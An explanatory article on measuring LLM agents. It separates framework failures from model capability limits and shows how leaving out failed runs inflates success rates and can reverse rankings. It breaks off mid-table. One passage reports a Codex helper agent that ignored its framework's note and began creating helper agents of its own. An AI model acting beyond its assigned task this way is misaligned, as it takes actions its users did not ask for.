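# Separating framework failures from model capability limits in the success rates of LLM agents

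## How an LLM agent works and the ways a run can fail

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) running inside software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, editing files, querying a database or running terminal commands. Researchers and developers test agents on sets of tasks with checkable outcomes and usually publish a single success rate. An attempt can fail because of the model, the software around it, the machines and online services behind the test, the task or its grading, or the limit on time or money, so the success rate depends on all of these.

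Separating model failures from software failures helps a buyer judge whether a stronger model would help, and helps an engineer who has to keep the current model judge whether better software would. Developers sometimes report a second, higher success rate that leaves out the attempts or tasks they consider beyond the model, arguing that the remainder measures their own software. To support that argument, they need a way to distinguish the two kinds of failure, although the model and the software work together at every step.

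### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It retains nothing between calls and cannot open a file. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that a model becomes an agent only when surrounding infrastructure gives it at least a memory that lasts between calls and tools to act with. That infrastructure is the framework, which much of the literature calls a harness or scaffold. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as everything apart from the base model, including prompt templates, tool specifications, orchestration code and verification scripts.

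Most agents work in a loop:

1. The framework builds the context, which is the text the model will read. It holds the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some record of what has happened so far.
2. The model generates a response, either a final answer or a proposed action such as a tool call with its arguments.
3. The framework parses the response, checks that it permits the action and executes it.
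4. The framework adds the result, or an error message, to the context and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when the agent submits its work, when an error stops it or when it has used up its budget.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses notation that separates the framework's role from the model's. At step t, the framework turns raw feedback and its stored memory into an observation, then assembles a context c_t from the task goal, the observations so far and the memory. The model M generates a proposal y_t from that context, written y_t ~ M(· | c_t). This is the only step in the loop that uses the model. The framework then handles the proposal, which may lead to several executed actions or to none. A log of an agent's actions therefore reflects both the model's output and the framework's handling of it.

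*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark whose tasks involve a database, a Linux system or a knowledge graph. For the database tasks, the opening prompt limits each reply to either a single SQL command to execute or a final answer, and allows three rounds. One task was to list insurance policies sorted by date, starting from the sixth entry and limited to ten. In the first round, the model wrote a query that returned only four rows. It corrected the query in the second round and submitted the ten resulting rows in the third. The benchmark recorded the answer as wrong, a verdict reexamined below.

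### Runs, graders and the success rate

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The grader is the check that determines whether the run succeeded. For database queries, Zheng and colleagues compare the submitted rows with a reference answer. For tasks that change the database, they compare a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the database's final state with the correct one. Each of their Linux tasks has its own script, which returns zero if the agent succeeded. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge.

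Every run also has a budget. The most common is a step limit, which caps the number of turns through the loop. Testers also cap time, money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which runs seven existing benchmarks through one shared framework, limits each agent to 20 steps.

The overall success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the number of scheduled runs, including those that crashed in the first second. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 runs out of 100. The first loses 35 runs to problems its model cannot solve and 5 to crashed machines. The second loses 5 runs to problems its model cannot solve and 35 to a framework that mangles tool calls. The success rate alone does not show that the first agent needs a better model and the second needs a software repair.

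Counting the runs that end properly helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues define a valid completion as a run that terminates normally and produces output the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. The rate of valid completions can be high when scores are low, and vice versa. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, the model Kimi K2.7 in the framework Codex CLI completed all 400 of its attempts validly and averaged 11.96 points out of 100. In the framework DeepAgents, it completed only 53.25% validly but averaged 58.65 points, because runs that ended abnormally still earned credit for the work they had done. A valid completion is therefore weak evidence that the framework worked well for the model.

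### Five sources of failure

The possible causes of a failed run fall under five headings.

- A capability limit is a failure that persists for a given model across a stated set of frameworks and budgets.
- A framework failure is one that the same model would have avoided in another reasonable framework with the same budget.
- An infrastructure error is a fault of the machines or services running the test, such as an outage at the model's provider or a crash of the container, the isolated virtual computer in which the agent works.
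- A faulty task has instructions, an environment or a grader that can reject correct work.
- An exhausted budget means that the run used up its allowed steps, tokens, time or money before the agent had finished.

The distinction between a capability limit and a framework failure depends on whether the same model would have succeeded in another reasonable framework. The function p(m, h, t, b) gives the probability that model m in framework h succeeds at task t with budget b. A failure in h is a framework failure if p(m, h, t, b) is low but p(m, h′, t, b) is high for some other reasonable framework h′. It is a capability limit, relative to a set of frameworks H and a set of budgets B, if p is low for every h in H and every b in B.

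The counterfactual depends on which frameworks count as reasonable. If a framework contained the solution to the task, almost any model would pass. Other frameworks differ in how much of the work they take over. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench with a framework written for that benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. Whoever applies the counterfactual has to decide whether to allow such task-specific help. The budgets also have to match. In another comparison Gertler and colleagues report, a model given one prompt and run as a single agent produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes for $9. Under a fuller framework with several cooperating agents, it produced a working game in 6 hours for $200. The improvement may be due to the better framework or to the extra $191.

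A capability limit is a claim about every framework in H and every budget in B, so it has no meaning until someone specifies H and B. "The model cannot do this task" means "the model failed this task in every setup we tried". Adding frameworks to H can reclassify a capability limit as a framework failure, but not the reverse. A developer who has tried only its own framework has the smallest possible H and will therefore find the most capability limits.

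Chance also complicates the test, because p is a probability and a single run is only one sample. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times. MiniMax M3 in the framework OpenCode solved 82% of 45 long software-repair tasks at least once in four tries, but its average success rate per try was 63%. When a task fails in one run and succeeds after a change of framework, the change may not have caused the success.

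Evaluators need to check for infrastructure errors and faulty tasks before applying the counterfactual. A grader that rejects correct answers will reject them from every framework, and the result will look exactly like a capability limit. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing business rules, follows this order. It first checks for test environment timeouts, grader errors and provider outages, and it regrades and excludes those cases before attributing failures to any agent.

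### Hard cases

Some common failures show how much the verdict depends on the comparison set.

Models often write tool calls as structured text, and a misplaced quotation mark or a trailing comma can make a call malformed. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strict parser counts such a call as failed, while a permissive one repairs it and carries on. If the repaired call leads to success, the strict parser's rejection was a framework failure. Following the format specified in the prompt is arguably part of a model's capability, and if every framework in the set has a strict parser, the definitions do classify the failure as a capability limit. *UniACE* reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3% when it was moved from a benchmark's original text format for database commands to a structured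 interface. Based on the run logs, the gain seems to have come largely from fewer parsing failures.

The counterfactual, however, is about whether the run would have succeeded, and preventing an error doesn't guarantee that. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report about LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In the report, the small model flan-t5-xl replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?" where the parser expected an action, and the session crashed. A more lenient parser would have prevented the crash, but a model that answers a task with a greeting would probably have failed anyway.

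A context overflow happens when the accumulated text exceeds what the model can read at once. Chen and colleagues describe two quite different cases. In one, a user of the framework CrewAI wanted a single database record, but the agent retrieved ten thousand. The framework put all of them into the context, and the next call to the model crashed. In the other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when its framework automatically condensed the long history into a short summary that omitted the edits. The agent then behaved as if it had just started, drew up a new plan and waited for the user, without any error message.

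The Codex case is a fairly clear framework failure, since the model could not use information that the framework had deleted, and a better summary would plausibly have let it continue. In the CrewAI case, the model made a poor request and the framework passed on the resulting output without trimming it. Another framework might have cut the output to a manageable size, in which case the test would classify this as a framework failure too, even though the model contributed to it.

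A model can give up early because of the framework it runs in, even when it is capable of completing the task. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a web-search benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. To answer the question, the model had to identify the team with the most Olympic women's football titles, its head coach, the coach's old school and the school's current headmistress. In the benchmark's own framework, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the coach, Emma Hayes, but answered "I do not know" after three of its twenty steps. In the UniACE framework, with the same search tools and live web, it found the correct name in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without text excerpts.

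The frameworks differed in several ways at once. The benchmark listed "I do not know" as an approved reply in its prompt and accepted any plain-text response as final. The UniACE prompt contained a worked example of a multi-stage search, and its framework let the agent stop only by calling a dedicated tool, so a bare admission of ignorance would have triggered another turn. The comparison cannot isolate which difference mattered, and it covers one question with a handful of runs. Still, it shows that a model that seems to lack persistence in one framework can finish the same task in another. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category called "premature termination" that would fit the run well, but the category describes where the trouble appeared without identifying its cause.

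In the last case, a model does the work but never submits it. In a run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to raise the pay of certain security staff by 15%. It calculated the average rate, found the eligible rows and issued the right update. Then it ran one more query to check its work, reached the interaction limit and failed because it had not submitted. This failure fits two overlapping definitions. It is an exhausted budget because a few more steps would have prevented it, and a framework failure because a framework that reserves the final step for submission, or adds a closing pass as DeepAgents does, would also have prevented it. The grading may also have contributed, since the same benchmark counts as successes some runs that reached the limit without a submission but left the database in the correct state.

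### Failures that belong to the pairing

In several of these cases, changing either the model or the framework alone would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues call such faults agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when the model produces a particular kind of output and the framework handles it badly. They examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI and found 255 such bugs (8.4%). Because the sample includes only public reports that attracted discussion, this percentage is not an estimate of how often agents fail this way in use. The most frequent symptom, in 108 of the 255, was a plausible but wrong result with no warning, which users are likely to under-report.

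The same model output can have different consequences in different frameworks. When a model called a real tool with an unexpected kind of argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, because it tends to pass the underlying software error through. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another try, and in 13 of its 29 reports the agent got stuck in a retry loop. CrewAI showed the user the raw error message in 5 of 7 reports. Sorting these reports by symptom would put one kind of model behaviour into three categories.

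A Codex report shows why it can be pointless to ask whether the model or the framework was at fault. A main agent created a helper agent, and the framework gave the helper a copy of the main agent's entire history, followed by a note to treat the next message as its own task. The model did not follow the note. It treated the inherited history as its instructions and began creating helpers of its own. A model that followed the note would have worked in this framework, and the same model would probably have worked if the framework had given the helper a clean history.

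Under the counterfactual test this counts as a framework failure, which means only that a different framework would have prevented it. The framework's code may have had no defect, and a different model might also have prevented the failure. Comparisons across several models and frameworks show that results depend on the combination, since the better of two models in one framework can be the worse in another.

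Users who report bugs and the developers who respond often disagree about the remedy. Chen and colleagues found that users offered a repair to the framework or complained about it in 168 of the 255 reports. Developers merged a framework repair in 62 cases, attributed the fault to the model in 39, and joined the discussion without deciding where the fault lay in 116. When one user reported that Codex had overwritten his changes to a file and suggested that the framework check file versions first, an OpenAI developer replied, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." Developers know their systems better than users do, but they also have less to fix when they attribute a failure to the model. A success rate that excludes "the model's failures" depends on these judgements.

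### Two published taxonomies

Some benchmarks classify failures by type, but these types don't necessarily separate model failures from framework failures. *UniACE* uses six labels. Parsing failure, tool invocation error and reasoning deficit describe the agent's decisions, while iteration limit exceeded, context overflow and timeout describe its execution. A language model reads the log of each failed run and assigns one or more labels, relying mainly on explicit signals from the software for the execution labels. *LifelongAgentBench* records separately whether the grader accepted the result and how the run ended. The table compares the two benchmarks' labels and lists the possible sources of failure behind each.

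| How the run ended | Label in *UniACE* | Status in *LifelongAgentBench* | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output broke the required format | Parsing failure | `agent_validation_failed` | Capability limit, or a parser stricter than necessary |
| Text outgrew the context | Context overflow | `agent_context_limit` | Capability limit, poor memory handling by the framework, or a small token budget |
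| Steps ran out | Iteration limit exceeded | `task_limit_reached` | Any of the five |
| Agent submitted a wrong answer | Often reasoning deficit | `completed` | Capability limit, missing information from the framework, or a faulty task |
| Machine or service failed | No label of its own | `task_environment_error`, `agent_out_of_memory` and others | Usually an infrastructure error |

Most rows have more than one entry in the last column because the labels record how a run ended. The separate fields in LifelongAgentBench show this, since `task_limit_reached` appears in both successful and failed runs and so cannot in itself be a cause of failure. UniACE labels only failed runs and has no category for a faulty task or for evidence the agent could not reach, so these runs still have to go under one of its six headings.

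"Iteration limit exceeded" makes up 32.4% of the labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as weak termination on long tasks. (A run with two labels counts twice, so these figures are not the proportions of failed runs that hit the limit.) One of their case studies shows another possible cause. Asked to name China's richest billionaire according to Forbes, an agent on the live web was repeatedly blocked from Forbes pages, used all twenty steps and gave a wrong name from the one article it could open. With saved copies of the relevant pages, the same model in the same framework answered correctly in five steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step-limit label cannot separate weak planning from blocked evidence, and their conclusion applies equally to the 32.4%.

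The model can be partly responsible for a failure labelled as an infrastructure problem. Zheng and colleagues list running out of graphics-card memory as a system-level failure. In their database tests, they added records of earlier successful runs to the context. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could run with 64 records, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, ran out of memory at 16. They note that reasoning models write long chains of thought, which add to the text the hardware has to hold. A machine with more memory would have avoided the failure, but a model that wrote less might have avoided it too.

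The insurance task from earlier has the status `completed` and the outcome "incorrect", which would ordinarily suggest a mistake by the model. Zheng and colleagues blame unstable reasoning and point to the faulty first query. Yet by their own account the corrected query met the requirements of the task, and their grader compares only the submitted rows with the reference, so the abandoned query should not affect the outcome. A faulty task would explain the outcome better. The reference answer may be wrong, or several policies may have the same date, in which case the database could return them in any order.

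A taxonomy can avoid the problem by recording the cause of each failure separately from its type. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) label the source of each failure as the agent, something outside it, or a mixture. If an agent keeps repeating a failed tool call and ignores the error message, they attribute the failure to the agent. If the call was valid but an outside service had changed its interface, they attribute the same visible symptom to the service. Identifying the source takes judgement, and two people who independently coded 150 failures from GitHub reached an agreement of 0.71 on it (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

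## How leaving out failed runs changes the success rate

After sorting failed runs by cause, evaluators often leave some of them out. This gives a conditional success rate, which is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs left after applying an exclusion rule. Some exclusions are easier to justify than others, but the rate is calculated the same way for all of them.

### One agent, five success rates

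Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each and succeeds in 62 of the 100 runs. An engineer reads the logs of the 38 failed runs and finds that 14 ran out of steps, 10 gave wrong answers, 8 had framework failures and 6 had infrastructure errors. The agent failed all five runs on four of the tasks. Of those 20 runs, 11 ran out of steps, 7 gave wrong answers and 2 had framework failures.

The engineer wants to know how well the framework works, and so removes the failures that seem to have another cause. The engineer first removes the four tasks that look too hard for the model, although the only evidence for this is that the agent never completed them. The engineer then removes the other three exhaustions, followed by the infrastructure errors and the last three wrong answers.

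| Runs removed at this step | Runs left | Successes | Success rate | Failures still counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62 | 62.0% | 38 |
| All runs of the four tasks | 80 | 62 | 77.5% | 18 |
| 3 remaining step-limit exhaustions | 77 | 62 | 80.5% | 15 |
| 6 infrastructure errors | 71 | 62 | 87.3% | 9 |
| 3 remaining wrong answers | 68 | 62 | 91.2% | 6 |

The agent is the same in every row, so a customer who gave it the same tasks under the same conditions should expect about 62 successes in 100 attempts, whichever rate the developer publishes. Each step raises the success rate because it removes only failures. Removing the last six failures would bring the rate to 100%.

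The order of the steps changes how much each one seems to contribute, but not the final rate. Removing the six infrastructure errors first would add 4 points, raising the rate from 62% to 66% (62/94). Removing them third adds 6.8 points, because the earlier steps have already reduced the denominator to 77. A claim that infrastructure errors lowered the rate by seven points therefore depends on what the developer had already removed.

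All six failures in the last row are framework failures, but the engineer found eight. The other two were removed with the four hard tasks, and putting them back lowers the success rate from 91.2% to 88.6% (62/70). Even this figure is hard to interpret as the framework's reliability, because the 62 successes needed a capable model as well as working software. A better model could turn some of the wrong answers into successes and raise the figure without any change to the framework.

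### Completion and correctness

The success rate can also be split without discarding any runs. Of N scheduled runs, let C be the number of valid completions. Every success belongs either to one of these C runs or to one of the other N − C. Counting the successes in each group and dividing by N gives an identity:

overall success rate = (share completed × success rate among completed runs) + (share not completed × success rate among runs not completed)

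In the invented example, suppose the 62 successes and the 10 wrong answers were valid completions and the other 28 runs ended without a submission. Then 72% of the runs were completed, and the success rate among completed runs is 62/72, or 86.1%. The product of these two rates is 62%, and the last term is zero because no run without a submission succeeded.

The share of runs completed measures how often the agent delivers something. The success rate among completed runs measures how often the delivered work is correct. The success rate among the remaining runs measures how often a run that ended abnormally still produced correct work.

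The last term is zero if every run completes or if no uncompleted run succeeds. Some graders ensure that no uncompleted run succeeds by requiring a formal submission, and some testers do so by scoring every uncompleted run as a failure. A reader can then calculate the overall success rate by multiplying the success rate among completed runs by the share of runs that completed.

The last term is positive when abnormal runs earn credit, as they did for Kimi K2.7 in DeepAgents on ClawMark. Zhang and colleagues apply the same decomposition to average scores, which include partial credit, and find that 17.4 of that agent's 58.7 points came from abnormal runs. The published figures imply that valid completions averaged about 77 points and abnormal runs about 37. Dropping the abnormal runs would raise the agent's score to 77, while scoring them as zero would lower it to 41.

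The gap can be much larger. In AgentSkillOS, a benchmark of 30 tasks, the agent chooses from a pool of "skills" (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) and produces a file. MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged 36.4 points out of 100 over 120 runs. Only 44 of those runs ended normally and left a new file where the task required one. Those 44 averaged about 95 points and contributed 34.8 points to the overall average, while the other 76 contributed less than 2.

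GPT-5.5 in the same framework averaged 97.6, and all its runs were valid completions. MiniMax M3 scores nearly as high when only valid completions are counted, but it is 61 points behind over all scheduled runs.

The conditional score of 95 is probably close to what MiniMax M3 would score in Codex CLI if every run ended properly. In the framework OpenCode, the same model completed 96.7% of its runs validly and averaged 93.5 points. The estimate is still uncertain, since the 44 runs may have come mainly from tasks that suited the agent. The main problem in Codex CLI was getting a finished file to the grader, and the conditional score alone would hide that.

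When an agent works in stages and each stage's success rate counts only the attempts that passed the previous stage, the last rate can be 100% even if many attempts failed earlier. *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (Dehury, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model proposes analyses of sensor data and writes a script for each. A validator tests the scripts before they run on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. With wind data, the model DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B proposed 50 tasks and produced 48 scripts. The validator rejected 17 of these, and the remaining 31 all ran.

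The "execution success rate" here is 100% because it counts only scripts that reached the last stage. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages (48/50 × 31/48 × 31/31) gives 62%, which is the share of proposed tasks that ended in a script that ran without an error. The output of those scripts could still be wrong. Llama 3.1 got no scripts to the last stage, so its execution success rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but Dehury and colleagues list it as 0%.

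### How far an exclusion moves the rate

Excluding runs changes the success rate by e(c − x), where e is the share of runs excluded, c is the success rate among the runs kept and x is the success rate among the runs excluded. This is the difference between the conditional rate, c, and the overall rate, (1 − e)c + ex. In the last row of the invented example, e is 0.32, c is 0.912 and x is zero, which gives the 29-point difference between 91.2% and 62%.

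Excluding runs has little effect on the success rate if few are removed, or if the removed runs succeed about as often as the rest. When a task could not run at all, however, the tester doesn't know how often it would have succeeded and can only put limits on that rate.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects, but omitted 23 whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure. The model scored 54.6% on the other 477. Counting the missing 23 as failures lowers the score to 52.1%, and OpenAI reported both figures. If the model had solved all 23, it would have scored about 56.7%, so its score on all 500 lies between 52.1% and 56.7%.

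Developers have left out different numbers of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. The research group itself uses 484 when it runs the benchmark. It calculates that omitting 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved all the others and none of the 16.

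The real effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI notes that at least one run on another version of the test had solved 11 of the 16 omitted tasks. Excluding all 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on that version only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omitted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5 Mini than the rest, so leaving them out did not inflate its score.

A tester who has the excluded runs can put them back and recalculate the success rate. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) does this for tests in which a simulated user answers the agent's questions. An audit of 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The study excludes a run for such a mistake only if the mistake could have changed a criterion the run failed. This rule is one-sided, since a run that passed because of a mistaken answer stays in.

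Exclusions for simulated-user errors hardly affect the results here. When recalculated without them, no agent's completion or trust rate changes by more than 0.8 points. Excluding every run that contains such an error, including successful runs, changes no rate by more than 2 points.

### When exclusions reverse a ranking

If developers exclude different numbers of failed runs, the worse agent can rank first. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and agent B in 70 of 100. A's developer excludes 30 failures and reports 60/70, or 85.7%. B's developer excludes 10 and reports 70/90, or 77.8%. A appears to lead by about 8 percentage points, although it succeeded 10 fewer times. Excluding 23 of A's failures would have been enough to put it ahead of B, since 60/77 is 77.9%.

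Even if two developers use the same rule for leaving out failed runs, it can remove many of one agent's failures and few of the other's. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 68% of failed runs in the framework Claude Code ended in a timeout, compared with 18% in Gemini CLI. The models tested also differed between the frameworks, so the frameworks may not explain the whole difference.

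If two agents with these shares each succeeded in 60 of 100 runs, dropping timeouts would remove about 27 failures from the slower agent and 7 from the other. Their reported success rates would rise to 82% and 65%.

Zhang and colleagues' results on LOCA-Bench show a similar reversal. The benchmark's tasks require the agent to work through long contexts and leave a set of applications in an exact final state. Kimi K2.7 made 300 attempts in each framework and succeeded in 25 (8.3%) with DeepAgents and 83 (27.7%) with OpenCode. Only 49 of the DeepAgents runs and 180 of the OpenCode runs were valid completions. If only those runs are counted, DeepAgents has the higher success rate, at 51.0% compared with 46.1% for OpenCode.

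All 25 of DeepAgents' successes were among its 49 valid completions, because none of its other runs left a state the grader could score. Its success rate among valid completions is therefore 51%. OpenCode's is at most 46% (83/180), the rate if all 83 of its successes were valid completions. Counting only valid completions ranks DeepAgents above OpenCode, although DeepAgents had less than a third as many successes.

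Scoring abnormal endings as failures, instead of dropping them, can also change which framework ranks higher. On the 45 long software-repair tasks, MiniMax M3 succeeded in 56 of 180 runs in DeepAgents and 55 of 180 in Codex CLI. Ten of the DeepAgents successes came from runs that ended abnormally. If only successes from valid completions count, DeepAgents falls to 46 of 180 and Codex CLI leads clearly. Dropping the abnormal runs from the denominator as well puts DeepAgents ahead again, by 53% to 43%, because it had only 86 valid completions against 127 for Codex CLI.

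Conditional results can also make a weak agent look closer to stronger ones than it is. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle, using four OpenAI models in August and September 2025. They started 16 runs per model and reported results only for the runs they counted as successful. A successful run had to end properly or reach the call limit, and it had to report the requested values and submit a valid file of scores, but its analysis did not have to be right. All 16 runs were successful for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, compared with 14 for o4-mini and 5 for GPT-4o.

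One measure was how much the agent's scores could make the signal stand out from the background, where 1 means no improvement. GPT-4o averaged 1.28 and o4-mini 1.78, a fairly modest gap. But GPT-4o produced a usable result in less than a third of its runs, compared with seven-eighths for o4-mini. The averages don't show this difference, though readers can see it in the number of successful runs that Diefenbacher and colleagues report for each model.

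### Different rules for the same failures

Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that end without a normal result. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives a run zero if it has no graded result, whether the agent, the framework or the grader caused the error. This group contains 78 of its 9,396 runs, so dropping them would raise the share of solved runs only from 39.5% to 39.8%. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes service outages, environment crashes and logging failures from its averages but counts timeouts as failures when the grader returns a result.

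Under these conventions, the invented agent would score 62% if every run is counted, 66% if the six infrastructure errors are dropped, and 86.1% if only valid completions are kept. All three calculations are correct, but scores in a table that mixed them would not be comparable.

*RoboAware* (2026), a study of robot control, includes crashes and timeouts in the denominator of its main success rate. For one additional experiment, it instead reports the success rate among valid completions, along with the share of runs that executed.

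Another option is to replace interrupted runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, requires three scored runs for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, or 768 runs. If a service failure or cancellation interrupts a run, a continuation or a new run takes its place. Wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory still count against the agent. The benchmark selects which runs to score by their completion time and status, never by their scores.

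Replacing interrupted runs with new ones keeps the number of runs per task equal, whereas dropping them gives less weight to the tasks that were interrupted most. Even with replacement, the score only measures how often the agent succeeds when the infrastructure works. Besides the 768 scored runs, another 345 ended in service failures, cancellations or similar errors, which a customer relying on the same services could also encounter.

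## Comparing the same model in different frameworks

A developer who leaves "the model's failures" out of a success rate needs evidence that the model caused them. The most direct test is to run the same model in another framework. In a crossed comparison, testers run every model in every framework on the same tasks with the same budget. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each framework, so they vary with the framework along a row and with the model down a column.

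### Model effects, framework effects and interactions

The table shows a small part of the grid that Zhang and colleagues published in *When Agents Fail*. It gives the success rates of two models in two frameworks on the 45 long software-repair tasks, each based on 180 runs.

| | OpenCode | Codex CLI | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% | 46.7% |
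| Framework average | 47.5% | 33.3% | 40.4% |

The model effect is the difference between a model's average and the overall average, which is +6.3 points for MiniMax M3. The framework effect is the same difference for a framework, +7.1 points for OpenCode. If the two effects simply added up, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode would succeed in 53.8% of runs (40.4 + 6.3 + 7.1). It actually succeeded in 62.8%. The extra 9.0 points are the interaction residual, the part of a result that belongs to the pairing:

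residual = score of the pair − model average − framework average + overall average

The residual for MiniMax M3 is 62.8 − 46.7 − 47.5 + 40.4 = 9.0 in OpenCode and −9.0 in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 looks like the better model on average, by 12.5 points, but it does worse than DeepSeek in Codex CLI.

All three quantities depend on what else is in the grid. Zhang and colleagues calculate residuals for the rate of valid completions. On the repair tasks, the residual for Kimi K2.7 in DeepAgents is −13.4 points in a grid of three models. Adding DeepSeek as a fourth model changes it to −20.0, even though Kimi's runs are the same.

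### Four models in four frameworks

The full study, from October 2026, is the largest crossed comparison covered here. It pairs four general-purpose frameworks (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). All 16 pairs attempted the 45 repair tasks, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, 400 simulated customer-service tasks from VitaBench and the 75 long-context tasks of LOCA-Bench. Only 12 pairs attempted ClawMark and AgentSkillOS, because those require reading images, which this DeepSeek model cannot do. Every pair made four attempts at each of its tasks. Including some reference systems and a stress test, the study made 52,168 runs.

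A shared adapter gave every framework the same tasks, tool permissions, resource limits and termination conditions. Each framework kept its own prompts, memory handling, error recovery and rules for stopping. The comparison therefore measures whole frameworks and cannot show which component caused the difference in results.

To summarise how well a framework serves a model, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called Fit:

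1. Each run counts for its score if it was a valid completion and for zero otherwise.
2. The average over all scheduled runs gives the framework's result for one model on one benchmark.
3. Dividing this by the best result that any framework achieved with that model on that benchmark gives a ratio.
4. The average ratio across benchmarks, times 100, is the Fit.

A Fit of 80 means that a model scored, on average, 80% as high in that framework as in its best one. Each framework's overall Fit is the geometric mean of its Fits across models, which penalises a framework that works badly with any one of them. OpenCode comes first with 87.5, ahead of Pi CLI (77.1), Codex CLI (73.6) and DeepAgents (64.2). It stays first if any one model or benchmark is dropped. The order of Pi CLI and Codex CLI is uncertain because the 95% interval for the gap between them includes zero.

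The best overall framework is not the best for every model. Codex CLI has the highest Fit for Qwen (91.2) but only 60.5 for Kimi. Fit compares a framework only with the others in the panel, so a framework can have a Fit near 100 even for a model that fails most tasks in all of them.

Averaging across benchmarks can also hide large interactions between model and framework. On the repair tasks, Kimi's rate of valid completions in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below what the averages predict, while on LOCA-Bench it was 14.4 points above. Averaged across all six benchmarks, the difference is only 0.1 points, so there seems to be no interaction.

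### Failures that testers would have blamed on the model

MiniMax M3 succeeded in 12.7% of its LOCA-Bench runs in Pi CLI, 21.0% in OpenCode, 24.0% in DeepAgents and 87.0% in Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 had a lower success rate in Codex CLI, at 76.0%.

The model failed 51 of the 75 tasks on all four attempts in OpenCode but only 5 in Codex CLI, so it could solve at least 46 of those 51. A developer who had tested it only in OpenCode would still have had good reasons to blame the model. Failing the same tasks on every attempt looks like a consistent inability, and crashes could explain few of the failures, since about 97% of the runs ended normally and left a state the grader could score. Testing the model in DeepAgents and Pi CLI as well would have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

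Higher token use doesn't explain the difference. MiniMax M3 used 3.1 million tokens per run in Codex CLI, the fewest of the four frameworks, and 14.6 million in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues point to differences in how the frameworks select context, manage tool results and decide when to stop. They didn't vary these features one at a time, so the comparison shows a framework failure but doesn't identify which part of the framework caused it.

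Kimi K2.7's ClawMark results in Codex CLI are misleading in another way. All the runs were valid completions, but they averaged only 12 points. Pi CLI gave almost the same result, with 99% valid completions and an average of 11.9 points. In OpenCode, the model averaged 70.4 points.

In Codex CLI, MiniMax M3 averaged 58.5 and Qwen 61.2, so the framework could clearly handle the benchmark, and even a comparison with other models would have suggested that Kimi was the problem. Many leaderboards run every model in one framework, and one that used Codex CLI would have ranked Kimi far behind the other two. In OpenCode, Kimi has the highest score of the three.

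Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logs. Sometimes Kimi's reasoning included a planned action, but the response contained no tool call or visible text, so the action was never carried out. This affected 6.75% of the runs in Codex CLI, 40.5% in Pi CLI, and none in the other two frameworks. But within each framework, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so the missing actions cannot account for a gap of almost 60 points. Kimi used 3.2 million tokens per run in OpenCode, compared with 0.17 million in Codex CLI and 0.06 million in Pi CLI, which suggests that in those two frameworks it usually stopped long before the work was finished, for reasons that are still unclear.

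### Reversals among stronger models

Such interactions also occur with more capable models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of four frameworks on three benchmarks. The hardest benchmark was a set of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Two leading models solved the following numbers of these tasks.

| Framework | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
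|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
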